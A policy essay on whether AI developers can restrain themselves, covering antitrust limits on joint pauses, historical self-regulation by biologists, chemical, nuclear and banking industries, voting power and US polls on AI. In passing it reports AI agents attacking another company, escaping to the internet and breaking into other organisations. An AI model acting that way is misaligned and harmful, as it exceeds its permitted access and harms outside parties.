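The second step may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against the harm. But they automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, including those in which competitors simply limit how much they produce. A joint promise to stop building better models looks a lot like that kind of agreement.

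Safety might not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product. But companies would have to risk years of lawsuits and triple damages to find out.

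The risk depends on the design of the pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes four versions in which a developer stops work after a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Felstead analyzes the legal position of each.

| Version | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the companies have not agreed to anything |
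| Developers agree to pause together | High, because courts may condemn it automatically |
| Each developer signs a contract with a shared auditor, who triggers the pauses | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| A statute requires the tests and the pauses | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Features such as binding promises, inspections and consequences for cheating would make companies trust a joint pause, but they are also the best evidence that the companies made an illegal agreement. A company can pause alone without fear of antitrust law, though the games suggest this is the option it will be least willing to take.

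Developers asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded by calling the request "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse".

Other officials doubt that the companies need an exemption. Justice Department antitrust chief Stanley Woodward has offered a meeting to any developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, who previously held the post, argues that the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety and that companies can make safe products without coordinating. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both views and cites a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks.

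Kanter is probably right about most safety work, since two developers can exchange details of an attack without agreeing on when to release anything. But the 2014 statement does not settle whether they may agree on the pace of development, as Amodei wants. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows that this question was still under debate on 17 November.

Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect defined kinds of safety cooperation, or that the antitrust agencies could publish guidance promising to apply the rule of reason. Guidance would help less than a statute, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. A law requiring every frontier developer to pause at the same danger level would both remove the antitrust problem and supply the missing penalty. Defenders of voluntary restraint therefore have their own reason to want legislation, because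 without it the companies may be unable to promise one another the restraint they say they favour.

### Before harm or after it

Most of the restraint companies showed in 2026 came after incidents. OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked another company, and again after a model reached the internet. Anthropic suspended tests and training environments after its models broke into other organisations. Amodei cites the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

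OpenAI slowed Astra and withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, in both cases before the model was known to have caused any harm. It slowed Astra less than a month after the Hugging Face attack, when it was already under scrutiny, but it was also following a rule it had adopted three years earlier. A written threshold can therefore lead a company to act early, at least while the company chooses to keep it.

The completed pauses in training lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI soon returned to work on its most capable models. These pauses show that a leading developer will accept a short, expensive delay while its rivals carry on. No frontier developer has yet stopped long enough to lose its place to a competitor, and in February Anthropic decided not to promise that it would.

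## Professions and industries that restrained themselves

Biologists, chemical makers, nuclear plant operators and investment banks have longer records of self-restraint than AI companies. Their results varied widely, as did the pressures on each group to keep its commitments.

### Genetic engineering

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Although nobody had yet come to harm, they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria.

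No law or funding rule backed the request, but researchers appear to have respected it for about seven months. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique and were asking for a pause in their own field. By contrast, most people who signed the 2023 letter on AI had no large training runs to stop. The biologists also had little money at stake, since Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, only in 1976.

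In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how research with recombinant DNA could resume. They agreed that riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits, including those with genes from the most dangerous pathogens. Lawyers warned the participants one evening that victims of an accident could sue them, and according to some accounts this won over the doubters.

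The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A university that broke them could lose its grants, but a company without NIH money could ignore them. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered bills that would have covered everyone, but it passed none.

In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the guidelines while racing a Harvard group to copy the gene for insulin. The team used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The public learned of the breach months later from a journalist at *Science*.

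No one has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA research, and the NIH later loosened its rules as the danger came to look smaller than scientists had feared. The case shows that experts can stop before harm occurs, but not that stopping prevented a disaster.

Critics object that the scientists at Asilomar chose too narrow a question. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that the participants reduced the risk to an accidental escape from a laboratory, a problem their own expertise could handle. Disputes over the deliberate release of modified crops came later. The wider questions should go to someone else, since a four-day meeting of biologists could hardly have settled them all. The White House Accord has a similar limit, since its four layers cover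 the control of AI models but not lost jobs.

### The Cambridge city council

On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA. Harvard planned a special laboratory for the work, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to stop it. Residents picketed city hall, and Nobel laureates took both sides. According to Cambridge Day, Councillor Saundra Graham described politicians as "us who are known to make crazy decisions" and thought scientists must be badly divided if the question had reached them.

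After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The moratorium covered only the experiments that the NIH assigned to the two most secure grades of laboratory, and the council later extended it by three months.

The council also asked for a review board. Some people wanted it to include supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but Sullivan (1976), the city manager, rejected that plan because he expected the two sides to take antagonistic positions. He instead appointed residents with no part in the research, including a nurse and a structural engineer.

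The local debate also raised problems that people at a conference in California could easily miss. At a forum after the extension, George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate, pointed out that the building chosen for the laboratory was 50 years old and full of ants, which he thought nobody could get rid of. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban* also quotes Matthew Meselson, another Harvard biologist, who had "no objections" to giving the board more time.

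The board recommended letting the research continue with extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council agreed unanimously, and even Vellucci voted for the ordinance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The City of Cambridge's ordinance made the NIH guidelines and the board's additions compulsory. GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) explains that the same standards applied to privately funded work, which closed the main gap in the federal rules. When companies began to plan commercial production, the council recalled the board to study it (McKibben, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, 1980).

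Scientists now credit the hearings with making Cambridge a world centre of biotechnology, GBH reports. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted biotechnology companies anyway, but the rules evidently did not drive the companies away. The Cambridge citizens were free to recommend a ban and chose conditions instead, which is relevant to Garrison Lovely's doubt that a citizens' assembly would permit AI systems to build their successors. But they were judging a risk of infection and had no reason to fear that the research would replace their labour.

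### Chemical makers after Bhopal

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. By 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 per cent in 1980. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the failures of others. The industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada in 1985. The American trade association made it a condition of membership a few years later.

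Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices, but the programme set no limits on pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

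King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies, using the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996.

They first weighted each chemical by its danger. A pound of a substance that companies must report after a one-pound spill counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then estimated, for each year and each branch of the industry, what a facility of a given size would normally emit:

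relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

Each firm's score was the average of its facilities' results, put on a common scale, with larger facilities given more weight. A firm counted as improving if its score fell from one year to the next. This method avoids treating a plant as badly run just because it is large.

King and Lenox found no evidence in two tests that joining Responsible Care helped firms improve. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. But this second test could detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, so it cannot settle whether membership made companies worse.

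The whole industry's emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, companies outside Responsible Care improved faster than before, while members improved at roughly the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted public attention to companies that had not joined. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

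The programme may have done better at reducing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), they found that joining significantly reduced work-related accidents. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction, perhaps because other companies had caught up.

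Members were also reluctant to answer questions. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 facilities to ask about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered all nine questions. When the group tried again in 1998, only a quarter were able and willing to give the information. The association had introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but these were not audits.

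From 2005, every member had to obtain certification from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. Critics had wanted this reform, but researchers have found little sign that it worked. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents.

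A likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices, so a plant with good procedures could pass while still polluting heavily. Signatories of the White House Accord risk the same result because they have promised to hire auditors to check for "robust" controls without defining "robust".

Responsible Care seemed to help the companies' reputations. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company hurt the others more after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the companies had set up the programme. King and Lenox warn that a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders can no longer tell good companies from bad ones. An industry can then repair its reputation without changing its conduct much, which leaves it with less reason to change.

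### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter federal ones. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joining meant giving up much of their freedom to run plants as they liked within the federal rules.

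The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), called the success of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations surprising. His title describes the utilities' position after the Three Mile Island accident, when another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against every plant. Each company therefore had a reason to care how the worst one behaved.

In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. INPO then inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About 20 inspectors spent two weeks at a site and several more weeks preparing and writing up their findings. A third were permanent staff, and the rest were on loan from the industry, though the company under inspection could not supply any.

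The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each nuclear site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president announced the grades to the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private meeting. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain the grade at that meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

Grades also affected insurance costs, because the utilities' mutual insurer saw them and charged lower premiums for the best sites. No company ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its cover.

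INPO could hire good inspectors because it matched the industry's salaries. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, about ten times the current funding of the federal centre that tests AI models.

From December 1984, inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, reported serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees who slept on the job. The plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not respond to their satisfaction. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut. INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan so severely that several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's private warnings had failed for more than two years before the NRC acted, so INPO's reputation for power rested partly on the NRC's power to shut plants.

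*Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, confirms that INPO had no legal authority over utilities. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that government regulation reduced competition between the utilities. Most had regional monopolies at the time, so a company that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a rival.

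American nuclear plants have since had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the NRC tightened its rules after 1979, and owners earn more from a plant that runs without interruption. None of the evidence shows how much each factor mattered.

The secrecy of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) kept safety information from the public. INPO showed its grades only to the utilities' leaders and the insurer, and did not publish its reports. The GAO found about 12 occasions in two years when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry, so the public didn't get information that the utilities had.

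### Investment banks before the crash

In 2004, no American law required anyone to supervise the parent companies of large investment banks. The SEC, the stock-market regulator, set up a voluntary programme to fill the gap, and the five largest banks joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. They agreed to hold enough capital and cash to survive losses, and to let the SEC examine the whole group. In return, they could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital their brokerage arms needed. Joining also spared their European businesses EU supervision, according to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC’s Requests For Additional Authority*.

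Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. In September, Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, Merrill Lynch agreed to sell itself, and the remaining two firms became bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. On 26 September the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme, which had no banks left to supervise.

In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), Cox concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work." He blamed the banks' right to leave the programme at any time, which had weakened its mandate. Examiners have reason to be lenient with a bank that can withdraw from supervision.

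Cox was asking Congress for more power, and his explanation drew attention away from his own staff. The SEC's inspector general found that the staff had repeatedly missed warning signs at Bear Stearns, according to CBS News' *Will There be an SEC Next Year?* The bank had also met the programme's capital and cash requirements, so a compulsory version of the same rules might not have saved it. The day before Cox's statement, regulators seized Washington Mutual, a savings bank under compulsory federal supervision. The case shows that voluntary supervision can fail badly, but making it compulsory would not by itself have fixed weak rules and poor examination.

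### What AI companies have and lack

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King looks back on his research and finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and on impartial checks. Judging by the cases, programmes also work only if one member's failure hurts the others and members do not lose too much business by being careful.

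| Condition | Biologists | Chemical makers | Nuclear operators | Investment banks | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member's failure hurts the rest | Partly | Yes, after Bhopal | Yes | Yes, but few acted on it before the crash | Partly |
| Restraint costs little business | Yes, at first | No | Mostly | No | No |
| Outside inspection | Through the funder, from 1976 | Compulsory from 2005, of management practices | By peers, insurers and the NRC | By the SEC, poorly | Partial and mostly by agreement |
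| Penalty for members | Loss of grants | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Higher premiums, dismissals, shutdown | None for leaving | None in the White House Accord |
| Public authority in reserve | The NIH and, in Cambridge, the council | General pollution and safety laws | The NRC | None over the parent companies | The European Commission; limited powers in the US |

AI developers' reputations are less closely tied together than nuclear operators' were. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents raised fears about the whole industry, and both Amodei and Altman responded by calling for a slower pace. But a business that loses confidence in OpenAI can move to Anthropic or Google, so one developer's accident can bring its rivals customers. The Three Mile Island accident helped keep the American nuclear industry from expanding for three decades, whereas OpenAI released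 Astra less than two months after the attack.

Inspection is improving, since Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit permanent outside evaluators. These evaluators would see more than Responsible Care's auditors did if they can examine training records as well as procedures. But AI developers could not easily adopt INPO's methods. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* notes that drilling companies would worry about exposing trade secrets and that their cooperation raises antitrust concerns, and both problems apply to AI developers.

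American developers can also still do what Cox complained about, because federal testing is voluntary. Export controls give the government some leverage over a company that opts out, but Congress did not design them to license safe models. A nuclear operator, by contrast, cannot run a reactor without a licence.

Offshore oil offers a rough test of how much public regulation matters. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The Deepwater Horizon commission attributes the difference to safety cultures and regulation. British law required operators to show that they had a complete system for managing safety. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, spent years resisting a similar rule in the United States.

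The institute also wrote many of the safety standards that American regulators adopted. One industry representative told the commission that these standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could already meet. The commission blamed this on the institute also being the industry's chief lobbyist. If the planned Standards Authority for AI also lobbied for its members, it would have the same conflict of interest.

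An industry that regulates itself successfully may still try to weaken the government regulator that backs up its efforts. In 2017, nearly four decades after founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry proposed replacing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) engineering inspections with self-assessments, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary*.

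## How much influence a voter has

Self-regulation has worked best with a public authority behind it, and in a democracy voters are supposed to control that authority. But one voter is a long way from any particular rule. For a single American's vote to produce a federal rule on AI, five things have to happen:

1. The vote decides a race.
2. The winner changes which party controls the chamber, who sits on a committee, or at least how one member votes.
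3. That change gets a provision on AI into a bill, or makes an existing one stricter.
4. Both chambers pass the bill, and the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto.
5. An agency has the money, staff and will to enforce the law.

Other people can block a voter's influence at every step. A House member is one of 435, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), so a bill to slow it might well need an override while he is in office.

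Voters can also have influence without deciding a race, because legislators may change their positions to avoid losing. That influence is harder to calculate, but researchers have tried to measure it.

### The chance of deciding a race

Suppose two candidates are competing for *N* votes. Nobody knows in advance what share each will get, but a forecaster can draw a curve, *f*, showing how likely each share is. The possible shares are 1/*N* apart, so the chance of a tie is roughly the height of the curve at one half, multiplied by 1/*N*:

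chance of a deciding vote ≈ *f*(0.5) / *N*

If the forecast is a bell curve with expected share *m* and standard deviation *s*, its height at a tie is:

*f*(0.5) = 1/(*s*√(2π)) × exp(−(0.5 − *m*)² / 2*s*²)

In a race with 300,000 voters, about the size of many House races, a forecast might have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The forecaster then expects the result to fall within 4 points of the forecast about two-thirds of the time.

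| Expected share for the leading candidate | *f*(0.5) | Chance of a deciding vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.97 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 54% | 6.05 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 60% | 0.44 | 1 in 685,000 |

If officials settle ties by drawing lots, voting instead of staying at home adds only half of these chances. The vote either breaks a tie that might have been settled the right way anyway, or creates a tie that might still be settled the wrong way.

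The chance in a lopsided race also depends heavily on how sure the forecaster is. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the chance in the 60 per cent race rises from 1 in 685,000 to about 1 in 131,000.

In a presidential election, a vote is decisive only if the voter's state is tied and the winner needs that state. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) multiplies these two probabilities for the 2008 election, using forecasts from the week before. The average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million. For the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) estimated the chance at 1 in 2 million in Nevada, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and almost zero in states such as Wyoming and Oklahoma.

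Voters respond to the same news and economy, so their choices move together and forecasts can miss by several points. Some older calculations instead treat each voter as an independent coin toss, which makes their estimates far smaller. If each of 300,000 voters independently had a 54 per cent chance of choosing the same candidate, the chance of a tie would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰. Gelman, King and John Boscardin warned in 1998 that models based on independence rather than data had led to mistaken conclusions.

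Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, presents a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that the chance of casting the deciding vote cannot be much below 1 in the number of voters unless the result is a foregone conclusion. The proof assumes only that the forecast curve has a single peak. In the example above, the trailing candidate has a 16 per cent chance of winning the 54 per cent race but less than a 1 per cent chance of winning the 60 per cent race, which is why the figure in the last row is below 1 in 300,000.

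A single vote has about the same influence whether or not lawyers and recounts settle very close elections. People often object that, because they do, no single vote ever decides the result. But a recount only makes the line between winning and losing less sharp, so each extra vote slightly raises the chance of winning over a range of close results.

### Why a small chance can still matter

A law on AI would affect everyone in the country, so even a very small chance of bringing it about could be worth a lot. Suppose a rule would be worth $10 to each of 340 million Americans, or $3.4 billion in total. In an evenly matched House race, a voter has a 1 in 60,000 chance of changing the winner, after halving for ties. Suppose the seat then has a 1 in 50 chance of deciding whether the rule gets into a bill, the bill has a 1 in 3 chance of becoming law, and an agency has a 1 in 2 chance of enforcing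 it.

Multiplying these gives a chance of 1 in 18 million, and the vote is worth about $190 to the country. In the 60 per cent race it is worth about $8. A vote can therefore be worth over twenty times as much in one district as in another.

Almost all of the benefit goes to other people, so the argument gives a purely selfish voter no reason to vote. Many philosophers, including Jason Brennan, think it fails for unselfish voters too, because the chance of tipping an election is so small. Zach Barnett disputes this in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*. He argues that voting is rational if the better candidate's victory would benefit the average citizen at least twice as much as voting burdens the individual voter, and if the chance of casting the deciding vote is at least 1 in the number of citizens. Even the 60 per cent race would meet the second condition, since a House district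 has about 760,000 residents.

A more serious problem is that voters may be wrong about the candidates. If a voter is 60 per cent sure that the rule would help, and thinks it would otherwise do equal harm, the expected benefit falls by four-fifths, from $190 to $38. A voter who picks the right side only half the time adds no expected benefit. The candidate who is better on AI may also be worse on health care or foreign policy.

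The later probabilities in the example are also guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The reasoning shows that voting in a close race isn't pointless, but not how much any particular vote is worth for AI policy.

### Whether governments follow public opinion

The best-known attempt to measure the public's influence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Gilens and Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in federal policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income Americans and among those at the 90th income percentile, who represented the affluent. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed it, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

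Gilens and Page found that average citizens seemed to have influence when the analysis considered only their opinions, but this influence almost disappeared once it accounted for affluent citizens and interest groups. A proposal had about a 30 per cent chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens supported it. Its chance was about 18 per cent when one in five affluent Americans supported it and about 45 per cent when four in five did. Interest groups also had a substantial independent effect.

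Critics used the same data to reach less gloomy conclusions. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that majorities of the middle class and the affluent disagreed with each other on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent got their way on 53 per cent of those and the middle class on 47 per cent.

Peter Enns argued in 2015 that the affluent and the middle class usually rank policies in the same order even when their levels of support differ. Suppose 70 per cent of the affluent and 60 per cent of the middle class want one policy, while 50 and 40 per cent want another. A government that listened only to the affluent would still rank the two policies as the middle class does.

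Omar Bashir found that the test can badly underestimate the influence of the middle group because the two groups' opinions are so closely correlated. The full model also explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

Gilens and Page accepted that some of the criticisms were sensible, but stood by their finding. They had already pointed out that average citizens can often get what they want without having any influence, because they agree with people who do. Because of this overlap, the critics' evidence about who gets their way cannot prove that the government listens to ordinary people, though the critics are right that the study doesn't prove the government ignores them.

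The critics concentrated on income, which is probably not the main division over AI. The finding about organised groups is more relevant, since AI companies can pay lobbyists to follow every line of a bill and most citizens cannot. Gilens and Page also found a strong bias towards leaving things as they are. Even when 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time. A large majority may therefore want AI regulation without any new law being passed.

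An experiment can test influence more directly by changing only what a legislator knows. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's proposed tax rebate. They sent district-level results to a randomly chosen half of the state House's 70 members. Members who received the results were much more likely to vote as their districts wanted, mainly in districts where the rebate was less popular.

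That is good evidence that some legislators want to follow their constituents' views but misjudge what those views are. But it comes from a single vote on a simple choice in a small legislature. In a later study, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators an online summary of opinion in their districts. Only 11 per cent opened it, and those who did became no more accurate about their constituents' views. Publishing another poll on AI may therefore change little unless someone shows it to a legislator shortly before a vote.

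### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

National polls consistently find majorities in favor of caution and regulation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about safety standards and the pace of development, and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the full Quinnipiac results on pace. Gallup and the Pew Research Center asked about regulation earlier.

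| Poll | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | AI in the US is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | Make AI companies "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development" | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | "Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated"; slow down for that purpose; keep the present pace; speed up | 30%, 47%, 14%, 5% |
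| Gallup, spring 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, or develop AI as quickly as possible | 80%, 9% |
| Pew, August 2024 | More worried that government will not go far enough in regulating AI, or that it will go too far | 58%, 21% |

The public is also suspicious of the industry. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,690 adults. In it, 43 per cent thought rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, while 9 per cent thought they would mainly protect the public, and 80 per cent supported federal power to block a risky system.

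Yet people also want things that conflict with caution. Quinnipiac found that 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China but would also like development to slow down. A legislator could therefore cite a poll to support a vote for or against a slowdown.

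### How the question changes the answer

Which regulator people prefer depends on the choices a pollster gives them. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) describes a poll of 1,000 likely Georgia voters, taken on 7–15 October. Asked to choose between more government regulation and companies regulating themselves, nearly seven in ten chose the government, as did 61 per cent of Republicans.

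In the CBS poll, by contrast, people wanted companies and the government to share responsibility. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents put the most trust in independent experts outside both. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that Fox News found little agreement on who should regulate AI, although eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach. Most Americans evidently reject self-regulation on its own, but they don't necessarily want politicians in sole charge.

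The 30 per cent who told Quinnipiac that companies should stop developing powerful systems are another example. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. The two results are compatible because Quinnipiac asked only about a pause until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. An advocate who reported that "30 per cent want to stop AI" would be omitting this condition, which made it easy to agree.

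Some survey questions lead people towards an answer. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for regulation, reports that 76 per cent of adults agree that companies should be "required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". The published results list this question just after one that mentions nuclear weapons and blackmail. The question also doesn't mention any cost or specify what would count as proof.

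Mentioning slower development, as Quinnipiac and Gallup did, is a tougher test, but not a very tough one, because someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast may see delay as a benefit. The Fox News question was harder because it offered a choice between caution and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. Only two in ten chose rapid progress.

Poll results also depend on the options given to people without a preference. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released the day after AP-NORC finished interviewing, the Democrats led by 42 to 29 per cent, and only 13 per cent saw no difference. Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only if people volunteered it. It also interviewed registered voters,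 while AP-NORC interviewed all adults, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The basic result holds despite these effects. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) varied the wording in a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, and majorities in both parties still preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. Wording matters most for the details legislators have to settle, such as who regulates and how strictly.

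### Agreement and salience

Salience is how much an issue weighs in a voter's choice, not which side the voter takes. Navigator found that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more AI regulation in October 2026, up six points from December 2025. But they ranked AI behind inflation and the economy as a priority for the president and Congress.

Quinnipiac's survey of registered voters contains another sign that AI is not a prominent issue for them. Quinnipiac asked which party would handle each of seven issues better. On AI, 16 per cent had no opinion, compared with between 4 and 6 per cent on each of the other six issues, which included immigration and corruption.

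The same survey found that 71 per cent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. In WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), Quinnipiac's analyst Tim Malloy described the choice as between a candidate who wants guardrails and wants to "slow it down a bit" and one who is "more go, go, go". The question leaves out party, taxes and all the other differences between real candidates. A Republican who picks the cautious candidate in the poll may never switch to a Democrat over AI policy.

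Little of that 71 per cent might count on election day. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 2 per cent of the voters in a race with 300,000 votes would change sides over AI. Of those 6,000 people, perhaps 4,500 would move towards the candidate who favours guardrails and 1,500 would move away. That candidate would gain a net 3,000 votes and the opponent would lose 3,000, which changes the margin by 6,000 votes, or 2 percentage points. The switches would change the result only if the candidate who favours guardrails would otherwise have lost by less than that.

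A candidate should therefore care more about that 2 per cent than about others who agree with them. A politician can sensibly side with the industry's few supporters if they are willing to switch their votes and its many opponents are indifferent.

Lobbyists also have more influence on issues that voters give little thought to. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that companies usually win on technical subjects that voters ignore, because legislators then depend on business for expertise and voters don't punish them for following its advice. That advantage shrinks when an issue becomes prominent. Much of AI law, such as the definition of an independent auditor, is technical in this way.

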